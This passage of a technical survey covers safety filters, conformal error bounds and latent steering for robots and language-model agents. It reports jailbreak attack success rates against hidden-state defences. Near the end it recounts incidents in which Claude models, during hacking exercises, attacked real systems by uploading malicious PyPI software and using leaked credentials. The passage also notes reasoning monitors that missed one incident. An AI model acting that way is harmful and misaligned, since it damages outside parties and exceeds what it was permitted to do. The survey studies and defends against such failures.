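UNISafe should still flag a sudden jump into the unknown. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative about single steps, and V records the smallest margin along a path, so a single step above the disagreement threshold marks the whole path as a failure, even if the disagreement falls afterwards. The greater danger is an error that builds up gradually, with no single step above the threshold. UNISafe learned V for the robot arms from imagined runs of up to 30 steps, where such errors could build up.

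*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* keeps UNISafe's margin and adds an opponent that alters the model's predicted distribution over next states. This guards against some errors that the networks share, as long as those errors fall within the changes the opponent can make.

### Adjusting a bound during use

A robot can also compare its predictions with what actually happens. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses these comparisons to keep adjusting an error bound. At step t, the bound q_t is the level that a fraction 1 − α_t of past errors stayed below. The value α_t starts at the target miscoverage α, and after each step it changes by the rule

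α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not. The step size λ controls how fast the bound adapts.

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the next bound more cautious. A hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so α_t stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

The guarantee has a short proof. If α_t falls to zero or below, the bound becomes infinite, so the next step can't be a miss. If α_t reaches 1, the bound becomes so low that the next step must be a miss. So α_t always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Over T steps, it changes by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since this change is limited, the share of misses differs from α by at most

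(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT).

The proof requires no assumptions about where the errors come from, so the guarantee holds under any distribution shift. But it limits only the number of misses. A rule that sets an infinite error bound on four steps out of five and a bound of zero on the fifth would also have a miss rate of about 20%, even though it learns nothing about the robot.

### Surprises in the value function

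*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to a latent safety filter. In its method, ACoFi, a network estimates the safety value Q of a proposed action. After the action, ACoFi computes a second estimate, R, from the new latent state using the discounted safety equation. If R is below Q, the action turned out riskier than the network estimated, and the error is Q − R. Otherwise, the error is zero.

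Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a bound q. The planner may act only if Q exceeds a threshold that rises with q. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The filter therefore becomes stricter after a series of unexpectedly bad outcomes and looser after a series of accurate estimates.

In the long run, at most a fraction α of the planner's actions lead to a state whose learned value V is below the chosen minimum. Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft" guarantee. It concerns the learned V, which can be wrong, and doesn't certify the fallback policy.

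In one test, the filter was trained on a simulated car moving at a constant speed, then tested with the speed varying randomly between zero and twice that value. With a fixed threshold, an average of 3.8 of the roughly 600 steps per run fell below the minimum. ACoFi, with α = 0.2, reduced this average to 2.0, and the car still reached all its goals.

A harder simulation had movable obstacles and runs of 1,000 steps. The average number of unsafe steps was 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. But both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run to about 1.2.

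Huriot and colleagues used the learned V to decide which steps were unsafe, so their results show that ACoFi keeps V high but don't show how often the car hit something.

### Errors in the world model's predictions

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, rely on observations instead. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state ẑ, and the encoder then computes the latent state z from the actual image. The distance between the two is the observed prediction error. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius q, and the filter replaces V with the worst value within that radius:

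V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z within q of ẑ.

When the model has been accurate, q is small and V̄ is close to V. The filter accounts for a wider range of outcomes and intervenes earlier if the model has been wrong. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The filter starts with the radius at the cap and becomes less conservative as it collects data.

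This resembles computing a robust safe set, but it takes the worst case over only the next latent state. V still assumes that the world model is right after that. The filter also searches for the minimum by gradient descent, which can miss it.

Cao and Bansal first tested the method on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle whether it used an ordinary latent filter, UNISafe or ACoFi. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below its threshold until the collision, because they had all learned from the same data and made the same mistake. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. Its two estimates came from the same value function, trained in the same wrong model, so they could agree and both be wrong. The world model's prediction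 error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

The test suits this method because extra speed produces a prediction error immediately, whatever the car does. A wet road is harder to detect, because a car coasting towards a wall moves just as the dry-road model predicts and the prediction error stays at zero. At 20 m/s, the car needs 50 m to stop on the wet road, so a filter that first brakes 40 m from the wall detects the problem 10 m too late. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive.

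In the second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The training data contained 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. To make deployment differ from training, the researchers changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or delayed its observations by up to four steps. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than the ordinary filter or ACoFi. When nothing was changed, it still had the fewest failures, with about as many successes as the other methods.

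UNISafe had even fewer failures under these shifts, but it often left the task unfinished because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and switched to the fallback policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than before, though fewer than UNISafe. They argue that an unfinished run matters less than a failure, because the arm can try again after a pause but can't undo toppling a vase. By that reasoning, UNISafe would be the better choice where any failure is unacceptable and stopping is harmless, but stalling could itself be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

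In the hardware experiment, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed recordings. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many, while the ordinary filter and ACoFi rescued few.

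In the third condition, images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late. Cao and Bansal's filter then rescued twice as many recordings as the best of the others. A late image can look ordinary, so the networks may not flag it as unfamiliar, but it doesn't match what the model predicts after the latest action. UNISafe stalled in simulation but not on the hardware, probably because the recordings kept supplying actions whatever the filter did. These runs therefore don't show how well a planner would recover after an intervention.

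With the extra search, each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

### How many misses the theorem allows

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. It has three parts, which for the simulated arm are:

- the target miscoverage, α = 0.2;
- a tolerance of 0.1, because the researchers chose the cap so that, with 95% probability, at most 10% of a new run's errors exceed it;
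- the adaptation term, which for λ = 0.05 and 100 steps is (0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 × 100) = 0.17.

The total is 0.47, so with 95% confidence the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. For very long runs, this limit falls to 30%.

The adaptation term of 0.17 allows for both too many misses and too few, but only too many are a concern. Since α_t starts at 0.2 and can't fall below −0.05, the same argument limits the excess to 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, which lowers the total to 35%. The hardware settings were looser. With a tolerance of 0.25, the published theorem would allow misses on 62 of 100 steps, with only 75% confidence.

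An average miss rate doesn't show when the misses happen. Suppose the arm carries the globe through empty space for 80 steps, then passes close to the vase for 20. If the radius is large enough on the first 80 steps but too small on all of the last 20, the miss rate is exactly the target of 20%, and the vase may fall. Such clusters are quite likely because a model that is accurate in free space can be poor at predicting contact. Even a miss rate of 1% would allow one miss in every 100 steps, which can be enough to knock the vase over.

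An engineer could instead calibrate on the largest error in each run, which would give a bound for every step at once. But a single noisy step can make this bound very large. Seo and colleagues rejected the equivalent for UNISafe because the threshold became so high that the filter missed too many unfamiliar transitions. In Cao and Bansal's method, a very large radius would make the filter intervene too often.

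Even if the radius covered the prediction error at every step, that would not prove safety, because V is a trained network and can be wrong about any latent state within the radius. Cao and Bansal say their method "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They add that the theorem assumes new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and that the filter can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

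### When the filter causes the shift

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a distribution shift *endogenous* when a change in the controller causes it. Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will walk. An engineer records its prediction errors while it drives with no safety margin, finds that 95% are below a metre, and then makes the car keep an extra metre away. Pedestrians notice that the car hesitates and step out more often, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones. The engineer can record new errors with the cautious car, but they lead to a new margin, which changes the car's driving again.

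A calibrated threshold is valid only for the policy it was calibrated on, so updating the policy can invalidate it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem and alternates between updating the policy and recalibrating, with a bound that allows for the shift each update may cause. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes the same approach to barrier-function controllers, adding an offset to the old threshold to account for the new policy. To compute the offset, an engineer needs a limit on how much a change of policy can change the errors, and has to justify that limit.

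A filter can cause a distribution shift even when nobody reacts to the robot. The error in each state may stay the same while the controller visits states with larger errors more often. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) therefore divides the states into regions, calibrates a separate error bound for each, and widens each bound using a Lipschitz constant for the errors.

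Extra caution can also reduce safety. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the fallback policy learned from runs in which the filter switched to it only when V fell to zero. Making the filter switch earlier did not steadily improve safety, probably in part because the fallback policy then took over in states it had not seen in training and sometimes acted unsafely there. Another likely reason is chance variation across only 50 trials, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

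An agent can't predict how the world will respond to a new policy, but it can compute how likely each policy is to choose each action. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses these probabilities to limit how much more likely an action can become than under a known safe policy, and sets the limit using data from the safe policy. If the safe policy fails in 1% of runs and no run becomes more than three times as likely under the new policy, the new policy fails in at most 3%. The guarantee covers the policy that the agent finally chooses, but the method needs a safe policy to start from and may need recalibration if the world also changes.

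The simplest remedy is to calibrate with the final filter already running. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, notes that if the engineer uses the result to adjust the filter, the distribution of runs changes, and the filter needs a new calibration or some other bound. The filter should therefore stay fixed after calibration, but this won't help if people change their behaviour as they get used to the robot. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which verifies a learned filter for robots that interact with others, assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the distribution and accepts that its guarantee may fail if they do.

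The planner also has to cope with the states the filter puts the robot in. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real robot arm. The planners were two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while a barrier filter kept it away from an obstacle blocking the direct path. The table shows the results for one of the models, π0.5, with 20 runs per task.

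| Demonstrations used in training | Filter | Runs without a collision | Sponge in basket | Drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but it pushed the arm off the paths the model had learned, and the model then rarely finished the task. The effect was weaker for the other model, GR00T N1.5. The filter lowered its success rate from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and barely changed it on the sponge task.

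More varied demonstrations largely solved the problem without increasing the amount of data. The demonstrations didn't need to include obstacles, so an engineer can prepare a planner for interventions without knowing which hazards it will meet. Without the filter, however, the π0.5 model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of those with unfamiliar ones.

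## Can a language-model agent be given a safe set?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If somebody only reads the text, the system to keep safe is the text itself. Its dynamics are known exactly, but failure is hard to define. If the model is an agent that spends money or steers a car, the system to keep safe is the world, which the agent acts on through its text. Failure can then be as easy to define as an overdrawn bank account, but the dynamics are usually unknown and much of the state is hidden.

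### Text as a dynamical system

The dynamics of text are trivial. The state is the text so far, and each step adds one token at the end. The policy is the language model, which its operator can run at will.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis to this system. Most language models are transformers, which store intermediate results for every token in an *attention cache*. The cache is an exact state, but it grows with every token. The paper's method, BRT-Align, replaces the cache with z, the list of numbers that the model's 20th layer computes for the last token. It also assumes greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so generation is not random.

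The model uses the whole cache to choose its next token, so z alone need not determine what comes next. However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all weights, different prompts never give exactly the same final state for the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. In principle, then, the last token's state identifies the text so far and therefore determines the greedy continuation.

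But two different states can be almost identical. For example, if a car's speed were recorded in the tenth decimal place of its distance from the wall, the distance would contain all the necessary information, but no practical filter would find it. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover a prompt efficiently only when they have the states at every position, and they leave recovery from only the last state to future work. A small network that takes z as input may therefore give two texts the same value even though they continue differently.

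BRT-Align defines failure with a classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. The margin is l = 0.5 − c, where c is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. V is the smallest margin the text will reach if nobody intervenes, whereas the usual safety value function assumes the best policy. Karnik and Bansal call a harmful completion "inevitable" if it will occur without intervention.

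If the operator can intervene, hardly any inoffensive text is bound to become offensive, because the operator can always end the reply before the offensive word. The largest safe set therefore contains nearly all inoffensive text. A policy of always staying silent remains inside this set, but it is useless.

Under greedy decoding, the operator can also find V without learning it, by letting the model finish its reply in private and running the classifier on each part. This is safe because the text does no harm until somebody reads it. A learned V is useful when users see the words as the model writes them, or when finishing and discarding replies takes too much compute.

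Karnik and Bansal train V on the models' replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection built around harmful requests. One version uses the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.99, and a simpler version labels every state with the classifier's output for the finished reply.

### How many alarms are false

On Llama2-7b, a model from 2023, the discounted version flagged 98.5% of unsafe completions and let 75.0% of safe ones pass. Because most replies are safe, wrongly flagging 25% of them produces many false alarms. The table applies the two rates to 1,000 replies from each of three prompt collections, using the share of Llama2-7b's replies that the classifier labeled offensive.

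| Prompts | Offensive replies | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 141 | 139 | 215 | 61% |
| RealToxicity | 115 | 113 | 221 | 66% |
| UltraSafety | 41 | 40 | 240 | 86% |

All three collections contain prompts likely to provoke bad replies. If only one reply in 1,000 were offensive, there would be about 250 false alarms for every correct one. Karnik and Bansal tested the monitor on versions of RealToxicity and UltraSafety in which half the replies were unsafe. There, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 20% of alarms false. The simpler version passed 84% of safe replies and caught 96% of unsafe ones, so about half its alarms on BeaverTails would be false.

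Karnik and Bansal report that the discounted version gives an average of 7 to 10 tokens' warning, but their tabulated figures show how far into the reply the first correct alarm came. The average was 7 to 12 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 for the simpler version. An early alarm is less impressive from a monitor that raises many false ones, since a monitor that flagged every reply at the first token would do best on this measure.

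### Pushing the hidden state

BRT-Align can also steer the reply. When V falls to a threshold, it samples random changes to z up to a maximum size R and applies the one with the highest V. The table shows the results for the discounted version. The middle column covers only prompts that drew an offensive reply without steering, and the last column covers all prompts.

| Model | Offensive replies made inoffensive | Inoffensive replies overall, before and after |
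|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

The columns are not quite consistent. If steering had repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies and left its other replies unchanged, the overall figure would be about 99.4%. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that steering made some inoffensive replies offensive, although the last column comes from a single training run and the middle one from five.

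The same classifier also trained V and graded the results, so the steering may partly have learned what this classifier accepts. In one published example, steering turned a reply about a violent crime into a question about how it feels to be a snowstorm. Across all prompts, replies became slightly less relevant to their prompts on three of the five models, while relevance barely changed on Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. A politely worded recipe for poison might never trigger the filter, and Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm.

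They describe the changes to z as minimal, but R is sometimes large. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose R = 100, while the longest layer-20 state they measured had length 80. A push of that size can produce a state that no text would produce. Nikolaou and colleagues' result covers only states that come from text, and V has no training data on the others.

### A polytope and a barrier

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region of a model's hidden states as a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), first turns the hidden state into a list of features y. The state counts as safe if

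φₖ · y ≤ ξₖ for every side k,

where training chooses the directions φₖ and the limits ξₖ. Training pushes safe examples inside all the sides and unsafe examples outside at least one. Before each token, SaP moves a hidden state that lies outside the polytope to a nearby point inside it.

The theory behind SaP treats text generation as a sequence of decisions with long-term consequences, but the filter checks only the current state. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) accordingly describes SaP as a classifier of hidden states. In control terms, the polytope approximates the region outside the failure set, and a state in that region can still lead to failure.

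SaP's main theoretical support is a theorem by Lindner and colleagues (2024). Suppose every safety constraint limits an average over all of a policy's behaviour, and several policies are known to be safe. Any mixture of these policies has averages between theirs, so it is also safe. The mixtures therefore form a conservative approximation of the set of safe policies. SaP's polytope differs because it separates individual texts and training finds it by trial and error. It classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly on three models, so it is not conservative. Chen and colleagues say their work lacks a rigorous theory.

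SaP was tested against nine kinds of attack designed to make models comply with harmful requests. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Under many of the attacks, however, SaP could make Ministral-8B's output incoherent, which prevents harm but doesn't give the user a useful answer.

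*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat sides with neural networks and treats each network's output hₖ as a barrier function of the hidden state z. Its method, BarrierSteer, labels every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including the harmless words at the start, so the networks learn to detect openings that tend to lead to unsafe replies.

BarrierSteer assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller chooses, dz/dt = u. It takes the difference between the last two hidden states as the motion the model "wants", and finds the closest u that satisfies

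∇hₖ(z) · u ≥ −κ hₖ(z) for every k.

To avoid solving this for many constraints at once, it combines them into

H = −(1/s) ln Σₖ exp(−s hₖ),

where s is a positive constant. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so H is never above the smallest hₖ. If H ≥ 0, every constraint therefore holds. With a single constraint there is a formula for u, and steering takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP.

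Tran and colleagues prove that this correction satisfies the barrier condition for H, so under the assumed dynamics the system locally stays in the learned set or moves back towards it. But nobody fitted dz/dt = u to a language model or measured its error. In a standard transformer, a push applied after layer 20 can affect the next token's layer-20 state only by changing which token the model picks. Most pushes would leave that choice, and therefore the next layer-20 state, unchanged, while an occasional push would change the token and make the state jump.

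Tran and colleagues say they use the assumption for only one step at a time and check again at every token. They add that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers being correct and gives no worst-case assurance about the text.

| Method | Assumed dynamics | Did anyone measure their error? | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align | The next z depends only on the present z and the push | No, though V learns from real replies | No theorem about the learned V |
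| SaP | None when steering | Not applicable | Mixtures of known safe policies, not the learned polytope |
| BarrierSteer | The hidden state moves exactly as pushed | No | Staying in the learned set locally, if the dynamics hold |

None of the three has a bound like the conjugacy error ε, and without one, a barrier proof for the latent model doesn't carry over to the real one.

BarrierSteer defends well against the kinds of attack it was trained on. The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests that were not in the training data, although that data did include all nine kinds of attack in the first three columns of results. The *adaptive* attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model, was new.

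| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

A low success rate for known attacks does not show that the learned set is right, since a new kind of attack still worked about half the time on Gemma-2-9B. SaP also did much worse on two of the models here than in its own paper, probably partly because the training and test data were different.

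A larger κ makes the corrections stronger. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising κ from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77%, and the MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. Even at κ = 0.01, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%. The other three models lost little.

### Guardrails that look at outcomes

Whether the output "steer left" is dangerous depends on where the car is, so a filter that checks only the text cannot detect the danger. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore define failure by what happens in the world. They also object to guardrails that only refuse, because refusing to steer a moving car can cause a crash.

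One approach is to model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a true state x, which the agent sees only through text such as a web page or a description of a road. An action is a string of tokens, which something else turns into a physical action. The agent's latent state z encodes its recent history of observations and actions. The safe set contains every z from which some policy keeps the world out of the failure set forever.

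One history is compatible with many states of the world, so strictly the definition should require all of them to stay out of the failure set, as with a belief set. Pandya and colleagues say so in a footnote, but they replace the set with a single estimate to simplify the presentation. If a fallen tree blocks one branch of a fork, an agent that thinks the tree is probably on the left would estimate "left", turn right and count as safe, even though the tree might be on the right. The paper's value function also averages over what might happen next, so a likely success can outweigh an unlikely disaster.

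The ReGuard guardrail is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning on the discounted safety equation. It scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with one of its own. The same guardrail can protect different agents without access to their weights.

In the driving environment, the model reads a description of a simulated car's position, heading and distance from each obstacle, then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. The car has only three state variables, so a filter with access to the true state can serve as a near-ideal comparison. The table shows how each controller did when it drove by itself.

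| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the filter that had the true state, and far better than much larger general models from 2024 and 2025, though today's models might do better. It is less reliable as a monitor. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but caught only 56% of those from which the fallback failed. It therefore overestimates its fallback's ability to recover, which a conservative approximation of the safe set must not do.

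Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as a filter on three other language models, and all three had their highest success rate with it. A monitor trained to recognise only actions that cause an immediate crash had fewer failures, because it stopped the simulation just before each one, which a real car at speed cannot do. Adding a fallback policy to that monitor hardly helped, even though the fallback had reached the goal in 82% of runs on its own. By the time the monitor flagged an action, it was often too late to avoid a crash. A monitor therefore has to account for what the fallback can still do, which is the information V contains.

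The shopping environment is simpler, and one can write down V by hand. An agent has to get a cart below a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. With k removals left, V is 50 minus the cost of the cart without its k most expensive items. Suppose the items cost $40, $35, $30, $25, $20, $20, $20 and $5. Removing the five most expensive leaves $45, so V = 5. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $60, so V = −10. The purchase will exceed the budget whatever the agent removes next, even though the first removal lowered the total.

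ReGuard succeeded on 7 of 8 starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The untrained model it started from succeeded on 5. With so few carts, these results show only that the method can work on a shopping page.

In the third environment, the guardrail advises a driver simulated by another language model. When it gave advice at every step, 84.9% of drives succeeded, compared with 82.4% for the untrained model. With a driver who only listens to urgent warnings, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. When the guardrail gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, it raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% for the ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% for the driver who only listens to urgent warnings. Even then, it intervened on 62% and 72% of steps, respectively. The guardrail's prompt also contained the correct action, so this experiment tests whether it can persuade a driver,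 not whether it can recognise danger.

This approach seems the right one for agents, because it checks whether the world can still stay out of the failure set. But it depends on a good simulator, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agents work in settings where no simulator reliably shows which actions cause harm. Their guardrail also has to be retrained if the definition of failure changes.

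### A safe set for the agent's statistics

Without a simulator of the world, one can monitor the agent's behaviour instead. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose this in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. Their Agent Viability Framework borrows its terms from viability theory. In the framework, the state is a short list of statistics, including how far the agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes have drifted from normal, and how differently it treats groups of customers. The agent counts as viable while three constraints on these statistics hold.

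The framework requires a system to monitor the statistics continuously, predict violations, and never loosen its own limits. To predict violations, it combines the distances to the three limits into an index between −1 and 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It then fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and calculates when the line will reach zero. For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 per second would reach zero in about 35 seconds.

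This estimate can predict a violation too late, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. Suppose the drift statistic is 20% over its limit, which gives a distance of −0.2, while the other two distances are 1. The index is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the predicted violation is still in the future even though one constraint has already failed. Under their assumptions, the estimate is an upper bound on the time left, but a cautious warning needs a lower bound. Checking each constraint separately would catch this violation when it happens but would give no advance warning.

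Marín and Chaudhary's main theorem is that the viability kernel is not empty, so the controller always has a permitted action. The proof works because the controller can always stop the agent, and they count a stopped agent as viable. They describe the theorem as "deliberately weak". Whether the agent can remain viable while running depends on how fast its behaviour drifts, which they leave open. Stopping may be fine for an agent that approves payments, but the driving example shows that it is not always safe.

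The larger limitation is that the statistics describe the agent's behaviour, not the state of the world. An agent can do serious harm with one ordinary-looking action that barely changes any average. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an attacker splits a large transfer into several small ones, and the index stays healthy throughout, though a separate check for suspicious sequences blocks the last transfer. They provide software and worked examples but leave quantitative evaluation to later work.

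### Real or simulated?

An action can be harmless or a crime depending on a hidden variable. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

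In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies scanning new packages. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database.

The incidents illustrate the theory well, although Anthropic does not analyse them in terms of safe sets. The hidden variable is whether the target is real or simulated. Uploading the package is harmless in a simulation but harmful on the real internet, so it is not safe for a belief set that contains both possibilities. Unlike the driver who reaches the fork at full speed, the model could always stop, which was safe in both cases. A filter built on this belief set would have blocked the upload, however likely the simulation seemed.

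The prompt encouraged Mythos 5 to leave the real internet out of its belief set. An agent can normally detect such a mistake when its observations contradict every possibility left in the set. But a good enough simulation could produce any observation, so nothing the model saw strictly ruled out a simulation. When bot protection blocked it, the model briefly noted that this looked like the real internet, then decided it was probably in a simulation.

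*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too simple. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read only about 1% of them that way. The model's observations contained the information, but its summary of its own history left it out. ReGuard relies on this kind of summary when it reduces a history to a single estimate.

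A better estimate of whether the target was real would not have been enough to keep Mythos 5 from attempting the upload. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still continued towards the upload in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped trying to upload by the original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

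An internal research model behaved similarly. It called off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time. Both models thought they were probably in a simulation and acted as if they were certain of it, whereas a worst-case filter would assume the target was real as long as that was possible.

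The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company. It assumed that the exercise covered the company because it had the same name as the fictional target. The hidden variable here was permission, so a filter would have had to track permission as well as whether the target was real.

A filter also needs its own source of information about the hidden variable. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Cyberattack classifiers, which the company had switched off for the exercises, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

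An agent that always allowed for its target being real could never take part in a hacking exercise. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent a trustworthy way to find out whether the target is real, or by making it impossible for the agent to reach a real one. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The model could then have been wrong about where it was without being able to harm anyone outside.

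## Could safe sets give guarantees for AI acting in the open world?

A designer can simulate a shopping page or a stretch of road well enough to train a guardrail on it, but nobody has a simulator for everything a general-purpose AI agent might affect, including people, companies and laboratories. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should still have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. They think testing alone is too weak because testers can miss serious failures. For example, ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

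### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of ever entering the failure set. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds this score. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" if the verifier's result lies within permitted limits.

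Dalrymple and colleagues don't make the safe set a separate component, but it could be used in two ways. One is as evidence for the verifier. If the specification requires the system to stay out of the failure set, the verifier only has to check that the system starts in a safe set and that no permitted action takes it out of that set.

Safe sets could also help decide when a backup should take over. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to check for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup if it finds any. The handover has to happen while the system is still in the backup's safe set, which engineers would have to compute from a second world model with weaker assumptions.

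The resulting proof would show that, in every world the world model allows, the probability that the policy violates the specification is at most some number p. This bound also holds in the real world if the model allows for what really happens. The AI itself can remain a black box, as with any safety filter.

### Many models instead of one

In the formal definition, the world model returns a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action. The set can represent both chance with known odds and *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody knows the odds.

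Suppose a car drives past 50 parked vans at 20 m/s, too fast to stop if a child runs out from behind one. The chance that a child runs out is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per van.

| World model | Assumption for each van | Bound on the chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | The chance is 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Set of distributions | The chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
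| Worst case | A child may run out | None at this speed |

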